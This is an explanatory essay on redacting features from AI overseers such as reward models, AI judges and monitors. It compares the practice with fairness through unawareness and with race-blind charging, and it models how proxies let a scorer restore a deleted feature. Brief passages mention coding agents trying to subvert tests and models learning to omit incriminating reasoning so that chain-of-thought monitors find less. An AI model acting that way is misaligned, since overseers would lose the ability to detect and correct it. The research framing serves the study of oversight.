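# Hiding features from an AI overseer: when redaction works and when proxies undo it

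## What it means to blind an overseer

Developers of AI systems cannot read every answer their models produce, so they rely on an overseer, which may be a reward model, an AI judge, a monitor or a human rater. They use its verdicts to train the models, select among their outputs or catch misbehaviour. Blinding an overseer, or redaction, means deleting or masking a property that should not affect the verdict, such as the name of an answer's author, before the overseer sees the material. Examiners do the same when they mark scripts by number, but they may still recognise a student's handwriting. An overseer may likewise infer the hidden property from the material that remains.

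### What overseers do

A reward model predicts which of two answers people would prefer. To build one, developers show labellers a prompt with two answers and ask them to pick. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, set out the usual recipe. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a labeller preferring the first answer depends on the two scores:

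$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

The predicted chance that a labeller prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' choices as likely as possible under its scores. A second model, the policy, then writes answers, and reinforcement learning pushes it towards high-scoring ones, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as.

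An AI judge is a language model that grades an answer or chooses between two. Developers use its verdicts to rank models on benchmarks and can also use them as rewards. A judge used for rewards is often called a grader. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes a grader as a model that reads transcripts and produces scores that feed into the reward. A monitor looks for misconduct. OpenAI gave one monitor a coding agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works), actions and final outputs, and the monitor was very good at flagging attempts to subvert the tests that the agent's code had to pass.

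### Why hide anything from them

A preference label records which answer won but not why. If labellers tend to pick the longer or more flattering answer, the fitting procedure cannot distinguish that habit from a preference for quality, and the reward model learns to reward both. Wang and colleagues point out that more data of the same kind will not help, because the habit is in the data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) lists many cases. Human raters favour answers that match the user's beliefs and mark down expressions of uncertainty. Reward models score an otherwise identical answer higher when a higher stated confidence is appended. On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, the top-ranked model in 2025 results picked the better answer 89% of the time when style favoured that answer, but only 46.6% of the time, which is worse than chance, when style favoured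 the other one.

AI judges have similar biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) defines position bias (favouring an answer for where it appears in the prompt), verbosity bias (favouring length) and authority bias (crediting a claim because an authority made it). It is unclear how much verbosity bias remains. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) puts it below 0.011 for all 21 judges it covers on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, and concludes that the problem has faded over two generations of models. However, on pairs built by lengthening an answer, *Judging the Judges* (2026) gives Llama 3.3-70B a score of +0.44 towards the longer version and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while Claude Sonnet 4 leans slightly the other way at −0.12. The two papers use different measures and test pairs, so both results can be right, but it isn't safe to assume that a given judge is free of the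 bias. Longer answers are also sometimes better, and when the longer answer was more complete, all five judges in *Judging the Judges* chose it at least 88% of the time.

Authorship allows a cleaner experiment, because an experimenter can swap the label without changing the text. For *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took thirty passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one anecdote in ninety-nine styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. They then asked 556 people and 13 AI models which version better matched the style. People chose the GPT-4 version 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with swapped labels, so changing only the labels shifted their choices by 13.7 percentage points. The AI models chose it 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped labels, a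 shift of 34.3 points.

The effect is not always that large. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), telling AI evaluators that a person or a language model had written a statement changed their agreement with it by less than one per cent. Labels probably bias evaluators more when they choose between a passage marked human and one marked AI than when they rate a single statement.

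### Where the blind can go

How a designer can hide a feature from an overseer depends on the feature and on where in the process the designer intervenes. An author's name is easy to delete, but removing length or tone would mean rewriting the answer. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) sorts existing remedies by whether they act on the training objective, the reward model, its internal representations or the training data. For blinding, it is more useful to sort them by where the feature can appear: in what human raters see when they label, in what the overseer sees during training, in what it sees in use, or in what it represents internally.

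The first place to hide a feature is the labelling screen, and a mistake there is hard to undo. Suppose labellers see which answers are AI-written and mark them down, as Haverals and Martin's participants did. Deleting the author labels before training the reward model doesn't change the results of those comparisons. Texts with a machine-like style will have lost more often than they deserved, and the reward model can learn to penalize that style.

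An overseer can have access to a feature during training but not afterwards. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* examines methods that use a sensitive feature, such as gender, during training but produce a classifier that is blind to it. Wang and colleagues build a reward model in a similar way. During training, they sort answers into bins by the unwanted feature, such as length, and penalise the model when its score distribution differs between bins. The trained model doesn't need the bins to score answers.

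*Epistemic Blinding* (2026) describes a redaction tool that masks names that may have appeared in a language model's training data and keeps the numbers, units, dates and category labels that the task needs. It prepares a blinded and an unblinded version of each prompt so that the analyst can compare the results. For some items, it is hard to decide whether to mask them. The name of a disease, for example, carries prior associations, but the analysis may make no sense without it.

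The effect of redaction depends as much on what stays in the record as on what is removed. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) studies judges that score how an AI agent went about its work. It replaces every raw tool output in the record with a placeholder, leaving only the agent's own account. Across 1,151 records, the main judge discriminated between runs about as well as before (a change of +0.023, with an interval that covers zero), while a smaller judge did somewhat worse (−0.047). The paper warns that a verdict that survives this redaction may rest on the agent's self-report.

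The last option is to hide the feature inside the overseer. Developers leave the input alone and change the numbers the model uses to represent it, which is concept erasure in the broad sense. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, try to separate the factors behind a text into those that reflect the intended preference and those that do not, and train the reward model on the first group. *SteerRM* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into more readable components. Lamparth and colleagues test a simpler version, which finds the direction in the reward model's last layer that separates long answers from short ones and projects it out. This makes it at least possible to target length, which can't be redacted from the text.

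### Two things a blind may be meant to stop

One aim of blinding an overseer is to stop the hidden feature from changing the verdict. This is enough for a benchmark organiser, who needs the judge to rank two answers the same way whoever wrote them, and whose work ends with the ranking. Training adds another concern, because the verdict can change how often the policy shows the feature.

Wang and colleagues produced this second effect using preference data in which the phrase "Yes, you are right." opened the preferred answer 80% of the time and the rejected answer the other 20%. They trained reward models on the data and policies on the reward models, then sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase on 92.67% of prompts. With their two corrected reward models, the figures were 19.78% and 62.64%. The starting model already tended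 to use the phrase, so the reward did not create the habit from nothing, but the choice of reward model greatly affected how much of it remained.

A designer can fix the targeted feature and still get a worse policy. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a reward with a penalty on length. The penalty corrects the score rather than redacting anything, but the policy faces the same situation, in which a feature that used to raise its reward no longer does. Average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. They suspect that short answers leave less room for hedging, which reward models already tend to score low. The experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one dataset, with four runs per setting, so the size of the effect may not carry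 over. The mechanism is still general enough to be a concern, because training keeps pushing a policy toward whatever still raises its reward.

Sometimes the second aim is the only one. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes a model's reasoning as a private space where training does not penalize its thoughts. Developers hide the reasoning from the grader, even though it may be highly relevant to a verdict, because a model that loses reward for incriminating thoughts may learn to leave them out. The monitor, a second overseer that does read the reasoning, would then have less to find. This separation is easy to get wrong in practice. Redwood Research reports that graders at both OpenAI and Anthropic have accidentally had access to reasoning.

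### The lender and the postcode

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from research on fair decisions about people. For example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids American lenders from discriminating by race, among other traits, so a lender might delete race from its files and train a model on the remaining data, including postcodes. Race is the protected attribute. Where people of different races live in different neighbourhoods, postcode is correlated with race, which makes it a proxy. The rule that a decision is fair as long as the protected attribute is not among its inputs is called fairness through unawareness. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) calls this rule plainly insufficient, because other features will generally encode the attribute redundantly.

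It isn't obvious that the postcode should be deleted too, since it may be relevant to the value of the house that secures the loan. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, concedes that there is no obvious way to say how strongly a relevant attribute must correlate with a forbidden one before it becomes worrisome.

The CFPB, the US consumer-finance regulator, has amended its provisions on disparate impact, which cover neutral policies with unequal effects, in a final rule titled *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, neutral criteria violate the amended regulation only when they are proxies that someone designed or applied with discriminatory intent. Another law firm's guide, Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement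 Standards*, gives the effective date as July 21, 2026 and cautions that courts may not agree with the rule. An intent standard is too weak for an AI overseer, because a reward model can score by author without anyone intending it, and the policy being trained will still learn from those scores.

For an AI overseer, the hidden feature corresponds to race, and the remaining input (everything the overseer still sees) corresponds to the rest of the file. A turn of phrase or a formatting habit can be a proxy for the hidden feature, as a postcode can be for race.

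### Recovering a feature and using it

A proxy makes it possible to recover the hidden feature, but the overseer's verdict may not depend on that feature. People often confuse the two when they argue about blinding. Recoverability is easier to measure than dependence, because one can train a second model to predict the hidden feature from the remaining input and test how well it does. The usual score is the AUC, the chance that this model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

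In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) used several standard datasets to train models for tasks such as finding disease in chest X-rays, without giving them the protected attribute. They compared how many positive cases each model correctly identified in the advantaged and disadvantaged groups. Then they repeated the training after relabelling every positive case in the disadvantaged group as negative, and tested the models on unaltered data.

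| Dataset and attribute | Recoverability (AUC) | Gap in true positives, original labels | Gap, all positives relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays, gender | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Adult (income), gender | 0.935 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Adult (income), marital status | 0.989 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Folktables (employment), ethnicity | 0.682 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

A patient's gender can be recovered from an X-ray almost perfectly, but the model trained on the original labels missed disease about equally often in men and women. When the labels were changed so that treating women differently fit them better, the model did so, with the same images and still no gender field. Where ethnicity was hard to recover, as in Folktables, even the most extreme relabelling changed the gap between groups very little. So recoverability limits how much an overseer can use a hidden feature, and the training labels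 strongly affect how much it does. The small gap for X-rays is good evidence that near-perfect recovery need not produce unequal errors, though it doesn't quite prove that the model ignored gender, since a model can use a feature in ways that cancel out in a group average.

A reward model's labels are the preferences of human raters, so they already include any bias those raters had against an author or in favor of long answers.

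Researchers have proposed four policies for blinding an overseer to a feature. The simplest is to redact the feature, because an overseer cannot directly weigh what it never receives. The second is to keep the feature on record but neutralise its influence, because designers cannot easily correct for something they have stopped measuring. The third is a causal test of whether the verdict would have been the same if the feature had been different, a standard known as counterfactual fairness when the feature is a person's protected attribute. The fourth is to leave the input unchanged and erase the feature from the overseer's internal representations.

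## The case for removing the feature

An overseer that never receives a feature can respond to it only through what the rest of the input reveals about it. This limits how differently any overseer, however biased, can treat cases with and without the feature.

### A ceiling on the gap

Write $Z$ for the remaining input and $h(z)$ for the chance that the overseer approves a case whose remaining input is $z$. Let $P_1(z)$ be how common that input is among cases with the hidden feature, and $P_0(z)$ how common it is among cases without it. The gap between the two approval rates is

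$$\text{gap} = \sum_z h(z)\,[P_1(z) - P_0(z)]$$

To make this gap as large as possible, an overseer would approve every case whose remaining input is more common among cases with the feature and reject all the others. The sum then equals the total variation distance between the two distributions:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_z |P_1(z) - P_0(z)|$$

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. An overseer that relies on $Z$ alone can't produce a gap larger than this distance, in either direction.

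Suppose an AI judge sees only whether an answer uses bullet points, and 60% of one model's answers use them, compared with 40% of everyone else's, so the distance between the two groups is 0.20. A judge as biased as possible towards that model would approve every bulleted answer and reject the rest, making the model's approval rate 20 percentage points higher than everyone else's. If both groups used bullet points equally often, the gap would be zero. So if nobody can recover the hidden feature, here which model wrote the answer, from the remaining input, it cannot influence the verdict.

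A large distance shows how much bias is possible but not how much exists, as the chest X-ray models of Ceccon and colleagues illustrate.

The guarantee also requires the verdict to depend on $Z$ and nothing else connected with the feature. This condition is easy to break in practice. A prosecutor who has already talked to the arresting officer has another source of information about the feature, and so does an AI judge whose prompt includes a file name with the author's initials.

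Deletion also guarantees that two cases with the same remaining input have the same chance of approval, whatever the distance is. A judge that receives no author labels cannot show the bias that Haverals and Martin found by swapping them. Deletion therefore rules out different treatment based explicitly on the feature, but not different treatment through a proxy.

### A rule that outsiders can check

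Redaction is comparatively easy to audit, because an auditor can compare the original file with the redacted one and count what the software missed. Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues did this in *Blind Justice* (2021) for a program that removes signs of race from police reports. One of the team redacted 30 narratives by hand, and they compared the result with the program's output. The program caught 97% of the roughly 3,000 items it should have removed, and 93% of its redactions were correct.

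The other policies require more than removing the feature does. A causal test depends on assumptions about what the feature affects, such as whether a suspect's race influenced where the police stopped him. Erasing a feature from an overseer's internal representations requires access to them, which customers of a closed AI model usually lack and which nobody has for a human prosecutor.

Another argument for removing the feature is public trust. In Poggio's *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif* (2025), Jeff Reisig, the district attorney of Yolo County, California, says that before his office adopted race-blind charging software in 2021, prosecutors could only say "Trust me" to people who suspected them of bias.

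### Does deletion cost accuracy?

In *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, Höltgen and Oliver (2025) argue that deleting a predictive feature often reduces performance very little, if at all. They draw on model multiplicity, the fact that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Their argument answers a common objection to removing the feature, which is that doing so makes the overseer worse at its job.

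Two models can be almost equally accurate and still disagree about many people, because some cases are borderline. If 51% of the people with a certain profile have high incomes, a model that predicts a high income for all of them is right 51% of the time, and a model that predicts the opposite is right 49% of the time. If a tenth of the population has that profile, reversing the prediction for all of them lowers overall accuracy by only 0.2 points. Höltgen and Oliver prove that, for a given loss of accuracy, the classifier that differs most from the best one flips the cases closest to 50%.

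A model that sees a protected attribute can sort borderline cases by it. Logistic regression adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability, so it gives every member of a group the same bonus or penalty before the conversion. The conversion curve is steepest in the middle, so that bonus or penalty changes the probability most for borderline cases. In Höltgen and Oliver's example, a bonus that separates 0.95 from 0.90 near the top separates 0.68 from 0.50 at the decision threshold.

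Census data from New York illustrate the effect. Models used years of education to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000. A model that was also given each person's sex predicted a high income for men with roughly an associate's degree or more, but only for women with roughly a master's degree or more. That came to 47.7% of men and 21.2% of women. The same kind of model without that information predicted a high income for 38.9% of men and 44.9% of women, because more of the women had advanced degrees. The gap went from 26.5 points in favor of men to 6 points in favor of women, while accuracy fell from 70.0% to 69.9%.

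The result held up on fuller data. Höltgen and Oliver used two US census datasets with millions of records and a Swiss dataset on unemployed people, and trained both logistic regressions and gradient-boosted trees, which are more flexible. Deleting the protected attribute sometimes raised accuracy, and never lowered it by as much as 1%. It cut the difference between groups in positive predictions by about 15% to 80%, but by only around 20% for race in the census data.

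Their practical case is an Austrian algorithm, never put into use, for deciding which unemployed people get job training. It gave women a negative coefficient and classed 5% of them, against 3% of men, as too high-risk for training. Defenders said that it reflected people's real chances in the labour market. Höltgen and Oliver did not have the Austrian data, so they built an approximation from the Swiss data:

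| Model | Men refused | Women refused | Ranking accuracy (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, sees gender | 1.6% | 2.2% | 0.680 |
| Logistic regression, gender deleted | 1.7% | 2.0% | 0.680 |
| Boosted trees, sees gender | 3.9% | 8.3% | 0.700 |
| Boosted trees, gender deleted | 4.5% | 6.1% | 0.697 |

With boosted trees, women were more than twice as likely as men to lose access to training when the model was given gender, and about a third more likely when it was not. The original Austrian model would have been harder to fix this way because it also penalised care obligations, a variable recorded only for women, and that penalty would remain after gender was deleted.

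Höltgen and Oliver undermine the assumption that deleting an attribute must make a model less accurate. They do not claim that deletion is enough to make a decision fair, and they warn against deleting attributes by default, since in some health settings the attribute may do more good than harm. They also did not compare deletion with other remedies, such as adjusting the thresholds. There is probably similar room to delete features from reward models without losing accuracy, because labellers often split almost evenly between two answers. But the evidence comes from tables with at most 28 columns after deletion, and free text offers many more ways to reconstruct a deleted attribute.

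### Race-blind charging

Race-blind charging is a closer parallel to an AI overseer because police reports are free text. In many American jurisdictions, prosecutors decide whether to charge a suspect based largely on a written police report. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues built a program to redact these reports and tried it in a large district attorney's office. They do not name the office, but the dates match the San Francisco pilot that Poggio describes.

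The program masks five kinds of text:

- explicit mentions of race
- some physical descriptions, including hair and eye colour
- names and nicknames
- locations, including street addresses and neighbourhoods
- the names of police officers, because a prosecutor may remember where an officer is stationed

The redaction replaces each hidden item with a label such as "[Victim 1]" or "[neighborhood]", so that the prosecutor can still follow who did what. It leaves the phrase "black jacket" unchanged, and it keeps gender, which can matter when judging whether a fight was mutual.

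Prosecutors reviewed each case twice. On the first working morning after the suspect was booked, before talking to any officer, a prosecutor read the redacted narrative, the proposed charges and basic facts such as the suspect's age and sex. The prosecutor then chose one of "charge", "probably charge", "probably discharge" and "discharge". A day or two later, the same prosecutor read the full report, looked at any photographs or video and made the final decision. Prosecutors who changed their minds had to explain why in writing.

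To test the redaction, the researchers had a team member guess from about 400 redacted files whether each case involved a Black suspect, as 43% did. This annotator had experience with the office's unredacted reports. Given one file at a time and asked for a probability, the annotator reached an AUC of 0.65 (95% interval 0.58 to 0.72). Given pairs of files in which exactly one involved a Black suspect, the annotator picked the right one 70% of the time, which amounts to an AUC of 0.70 (0.64 to 0.76). A model trained only on the alleged offences reached an AUC of 0.63 (0.58 to 0.68). The researchers concluded that the redaction was close to the practical limit, since a prosecutor has to know what the suspect is accused of.

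The Computational Policy Lab, the group behind the software, says in *Mitigating bias in charging decisions with automated race redaction* that the program comes close to the "theoretical limit". That is too generous, because a classifier that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained on the redacted files reached 0.75 (0.71 to 0.78), clearly above the offence-only model. The difference was larger for white suspects, at 0.69 against 0.55. The classifier averaged the word vectors in each narrative, which discards word order, so a current language model would probably score higher. The redaction still removed a great deal, since a model given the full files without the race field reached 0.92.

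The effect on charging was small. Prosecutors charged 57% of the cases that had a blind review and 52% of those that did not. After adjustment for the type of crime, the suspect's record, the individual prosecutor and other factors, the odds of a charge were 0.9 times as high with a blind review, with an interval from 0.6 to 1.4. The raw difference was larger for Hispanic suspects, at 68% with a blind review and 51% without, but it was also not statistically significant after adjustment. The study was not a proper randomised trial, because although the software selected cases at random, a supervisor could reassign them and prosecutors could skip the blind review.

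This null result is weak evidence about whether blinding works, because even a perfect blind would have changed very little if there was hardly any bias to begin with. The researchers had examined six years of earlier decisions in the same office and found no significant difference in charging between white suspects and Black or Hispanic ones, after adjusting for the facts of the case.

### What the redacted files still allow

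The guarantee needs a total variation distance, and the study reports AUCs. The two are related. Imagine a reader who sorts files by how likely they are to involve a Black suspect and flags all those above some cut-off. The share of correct flags among the cases with a Black suspect, minus the share of false flags among the rest, can never exceed the distance, and the best possible reader reaches it at some cut-off. Working out the smallest and largest AUC that such a reader could have for a given distance, and then solving for the distance, gives

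$$1 - \sqrt{2(1 - \mathrm{AUC})} \;\le\; \mathrm{TV} \;\le\; 2\,\mathrm{AUC} - 1$$

| What the reader sees | AUC | Distance, if no reader could do better |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged offences only | 0.63 | 0.14 to 0.26 |
| Redacted file, human annotator | 0.70 | 0.23 to 0.40 |
| Redacted file, classifier | 0.75 | 0.29 to 0.50 |
| Full file without the race field | 0.92 | 0.60 to 0.84 |

If the annotator's 0.70 were the best anyone could do, a prosecutor determined to discriminate could make the charging rate for cases with Black suspects differ from the rate for other cases by at least 23 points, and perhaps by as much as 40. The classifier did better than the annotator, so the true range is higher. The lower figure in each row holds even if a better reader exists, but the upper figure depends on there being none, so a reader's failure to guess the feature cannot prove that the distance is small.

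These limits are very loose, given that the overall charging rate was just over 50%. They describe the worst case, a prosecutor who ignores the evidence and uses the file only to guess race. Real decision-makers may not use a clue even when they can see it. *Are Juries Racially Discriminatory*, a 2025 working paper, studies grand juries that see a defendant's name but not the defendant's race. Three tests that compare defendants with more and less distinctively Black names all indicate that the juries did not discriminate.

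Better software could tighten the limits only so far. Any file that includes the alleged offence is at least as revealing as the offence alone, so the distance cannot fall below the distance for offences, which is at least 0.14. Blanking out every word would bring it to zero, but then the prosecutor could not decide anything. The same problem arises whenever information needed for the verdict also reveals the hidden feature. For an AI judge, assessing whether an answer is complete usually reveals something about its length, and assessing its quality reveals something about which model wrote it, if one model is better.

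A designer can still aim for a weaker guarantee that compares only cases with the same alleged offence. Among those cases, the gap between groups cannot exceed the distance between the groups' redacted files, and better redaction can bring that distance close to zero. This target is more useful because it leaves out differences in what the police accuse each group of. The pilot was too small to measure the distance, with about 400 files spread over some twenty kinds of crime.

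The narrower target does not address one kind of unfairness. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues give the example of a prosecutor who charges crack cocaine cases more readily than powder cocaine cases. Minorities make up a larger share of crack users, so the policy falls more heavily on them even if every decision is blind. Public defenders raise a similar point about the police. Brendon Woods, the chief public defender of Alameda County, told Poggio that the cases reaching prosecutors still come from overpoliced neighbourhoods.

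### From "all means" to "direct means"

California has written race-blind charging into law. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2778*, as introduced in February 2022, required a first review of case files stripped of "all means" of identifying the race of a suspect, victim or witness. A California Senate committee's analysis of the bill used the same phrase, but the enacted law says "direct means". Whatever the legislators' reasons for the change, no redaction could have met the earlier standard, because the alleged offence is itself a weak means of identifying race.

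In practice the duty is narrower still. The Commission on State Mandates' *Race-Blind Charging* (2026), a ruling on whether the state must reimburse local governments for the work, holds that prosecutors only have to redact the narrative part of the police report. Many offices redact more. The Computational Policy Lab supplies its software to 34 of California's 58 counties, according to Poggio, and the software also removes the names of neighbourhoods and businesses, since an incident's location can strongly hint at race. The current version uses a language model to find these names.

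The law also lets prosecutors exempt types of cases in which a blind review makes little sense, such as hate crimes, where race can be part of the offence, and fights caught on video. In other cases, prosecutors must record and explain any final decision that reverses the blind one. Counties must collect the data, which makes it possible to compare blind and unblinded decisions.

Blind review can be expensive, even though the rule is simple to state. Santa Clara County estimated its costs at about $2 million for the 2024–25 financial year and $4.3 million for the next, while the much smaller Sutter County estimated about $39,000 for 2024–25. Prosecutors who use the lab's software told its researchers that blind review adds about 20% to the time they spend on a case, though that figure is anecdotal. Much of this money and time goes to running a second review by hand, which an AI overseer would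 not need.

### The trial

A larger experiment should provide the best evidence on whether blinding changes charging decisions. Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) registered a randomised trial, also titled *Blind Justice*, with five sites and a planned 49,000 cases. A computer assigns each case to either the office's usual procedure or the two-stage review. The main outcome is the difference in charging rates between Black or Hispanic arrestees and everyone else. The researchers also want to know whether blinding makes prosecutors harsher in general, for instance because a file without names arouses less sympathy.

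The trial was designed to detect small effects. If prosecutors charge Black and Hispanic arrestees 2.75 percentage points more often than white ones, and blinding removes 90% of that gap, a trial of this size should detect the change about 81% of the time. The mathematical guarantee for the redacted files in the pilot allowed a gap of at least 29 points, roughly ten times as large. That is far too loose to settle whether blinding prevents bias of a realistic size, so the effect has to be measured.

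In July 2025, Poggio reported that findings might appear in 2026. The trial's registry entry lists no results, and none appear to have come out as of early December 2026. Chohlas-Wood told Poggio that the trial might find no benefit, and that he would be fine with that.

Even a clear result should be applied to AI overseers with care, because the prosecutor's final decision is not blind, whereas an AI judge can decide on the redacted material alone. In the pilot, prosecutors reversed their first decision in 144 of 416 cases (35%), dropping 95 they had meant to charge and charging 49 they had meant to drop. Most of these reversals may have had nothing to do with race, since the second review also brought new evidence. Reisig told Route Fifty's *County DA pilots race-blind charging algorithm* (2021) that he saw no sign in Yolo County of prosecutors changing their minds because they had learned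 a suspect's race. But the total variation bound covers only the first decision, and the trial will measure the second.

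## The case that proxies bring the feature back

The total variation bound shows how much a biased overseer could do with a redacted file. Critics of deletion argue that ordinary training produces some of that bias without anyone intending it. If the labels favour cases with the hidden feature, an overseer can predict the labels better by inferring which cases have it, and the remaining input often contains enough clues to do so.

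### Redundant encoding

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) includes a "Catalog of Evils", an informal list of ways to discriminate against a group. The most blatant is to test openly for membership. A subtler way is to replace that test with one that is equivalent in practice because other information encodes membership. The paper calls this a successful attack on "fairness through blindness", its name for fairness through unawareness. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) rejects fairness through unawareness for the same reason. Its term for the information other features carry about group membership is "redundant encodings".

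Redlining, in which lenders refuse loans to whole neighbourhoods because the residents are poor or people of colour, is the best-known case. Redlining is deliberate, but a redundant encoding can have the same effect when nobody knows about it. Dwork and colleagues consider a Facebook user who deletes the profile fields for sex and "interested in". The rest of his history almost certainly still reveals his sexual orientation. They cite an informal study that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the stated preferences of his male friends. They warn that the user, the advertising network and the advertisers may all be unaware of such encodings. A designer who redacts an overseer's input has the same problem and can't remove clues they haven't noticed.

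### How training restores a deleted feature

A simple model shows how much of a deleted feature's influence comes back. Suppose that two AI models each wrote half of a set of answers, and that raters add half a point to every answer from one of them. Let $Q$ be an answer's quality, let $A$ be 1 if the favoured model wrote it and 0 otherwise, and let $g$ be the size of the raters' bonus. The raters' label is

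$$Y = Q + gA$$

with $g = 0.5$. Assume that the two models write equally good answers, so that $A$ is independent of $Q$. The designer deletes the author's name and trains a scorer on the remaining input $Z$.

A scorer trained to minimise squared error learns the average label among cases with the same remaining input. Suppose that $Z$ shows the quality of the answer, and that the clues to authorship have no bearing on quality. The scorer then learns

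$$E[Y \mid Z] = Q + g\,E[A \mid Z]$$

The last term is the raters' bonus multiplied by the probability that the favoured model wrote the answer, given everything the scorer can see. When the name is deleted, this estimate takes its place.

To find the gap that remains, take the average of that last term among the favoured model's answers and subtract its average among the other model's answers. For a feature that is either present or absent, the result is

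$$\text{remaining gap} = g \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[A \mid Z])}{\mathrm{Var}(A)}$$

The fraction is the share of the variance in $A$ that $Z$ explains. It is 0 if the remaining input contains no information about authorship and 1 if it determines authorship completely.

Now suppose that $Z$ contains one proxy, a stock phrase that appears in 90% of the favoured model's answers and 10% of the other's. An answer with the phrase has a 90% chance of coming from the favoured model, so the scorer adds 0.45 points. An answer without it gets 0.05. The favoured model's answers receive an average bonus of 0.41 points and the other model's 0.09, a gap of 0.32. Deleting the name therefore removes only 36% of the raters' bias.

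Weak proxies do much less harm. If the phrase appears in 60% of one model's answers and 40% of the other's, the scorer adds 0.30 points when the phrase is present and 0.20 when it's absent. The remaining gap is 0.02 points, or 4% of the original. The share falls so quickly because a weak proxy differs less between the two models and the scorer gives it less weight.

The formula is exact for a scorer trained on numerical ratings with squared error, but only approximate for a reward model, which learns from choices between answers. The mechanism is the same, because a reward model also fits the raters' choices better if it can estimate who wrote each answer.

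### Many weak clues

Text rarely contains just one clue. An author may have slight preferences in punctuation, sentence length, headings and choice of examples, each nearly useless alone. The table shows what happens when a scorer combines several clues that each match the author 60% of the time and are independent of one another given the author.

| Number of 60% clues | Accuracy of a majority guess | Share of the gap that survives | Remaining gap (of 0.5) |
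|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 4% | 0.02 |
| 5 | 68% | 17% | 0.09 |
| 11 | 75% | 33% | 0.16 |
| 21 | 83% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 51 | 93% | 78% | 0.39 |

Fifty-one weak clues preserve more of the bias than a single clue that is right 90% of the time. A designer who checked the clues one by one would find each barely better than a coin toss and might leave all fifty-one in place.

The table overstates what fifty-one real habits of style would reveal, because real habits overlap. A model that uses many headings probably uses many bullet points too, and the second habit adds little once the scorer has the first. If all fifty-one clues were identical, the surviving share would stay at 4%.

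A more capable overseer can therefore undo a redaction that worked on a weaker one. From the same redacted text, a scorer that can use only one of the clues keeps 4% of the raters' bias, while one that combines all of them keeps 78%. Designers who upgrade their reward model or judge can't assume that an old redaction still works. But capability does not create the bias. If the raters don't care who wrote an answer, $g$ is zero, and identifying the author doesn't help a scorer fit their labels.

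Ceccon and colleagues provide evidence that biased labels and proxies both matter. In a milder version of their extreme test, they relabelled one in five of the disadvantaged group's positive cases as negative. In the Adult income data, where gender is easy to recover, the gap in true positives between men and women rose from 0.08 to 0.21. In Folktables, where ethnicity is hard to recover, the gap between ethnic groups stayed at 0.05. They then removed the inputs most closely correlated with the protected attribute, one at a time. As the attribute became harder to recover, the bad labels widened the gap less.

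In Folktables, the bad labels did a different kind of harm. The model could not reliably infer which group the relabelled cases came from, so it also missed more positive cases in the advantaged group. The formula predicts this spread. If the remaining input carries no information about $A$, the scorer gives every case the average bonus or penalty, which removes the gap but leaves the scores wrong.

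The formula also makes it harder to interpret Höltgen and Oliver's finding that deletion reduces accuracy only slightly. In the example, deleting the name increases the squared error by $g^2\,\mathrm{Var}(A)$ times the share of the variance that the scorer cannot recover. The increase is 0.0625 with no clues but only 0.014 with fifty-one, because the scorer has reconstructed most of what the designer deleted. A small loss of accuracy can mean that the feature hardly mattered or that the model recovered it. Both probably contributed to Höltgen and Oliver's results, since deletion narrowed the gaps without closing them.

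*Fairness without Sensitive Attributes via Knowledge Sharing* (Ni, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that keeping only the verdicts an overseer is most confident about could widen the gaps in error rates between groups. The researchers trained a classifier without race on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether offenders will reoffend, and compared its error rates for two racial groups. The largest gap was 13 percentage points where the classifier's confidence was below 60%, but the gaps were 35 to 37 points where it was above 80%. In a second dataset, on income, only some of the error measures showed the same pattern. The researchers suspect biased labels are the cause, which fits the mechanism above. Real differences between the groups could also produce larger gaps among confident predictions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of proxies.

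### Deleting the proxies as well

If the remaining input reveals the feature, a designer could also delete the parts that reveal it. In the example, this removes no useful information because the stock phrase has no bearing on quality, but in practice most clues are useful for the task.

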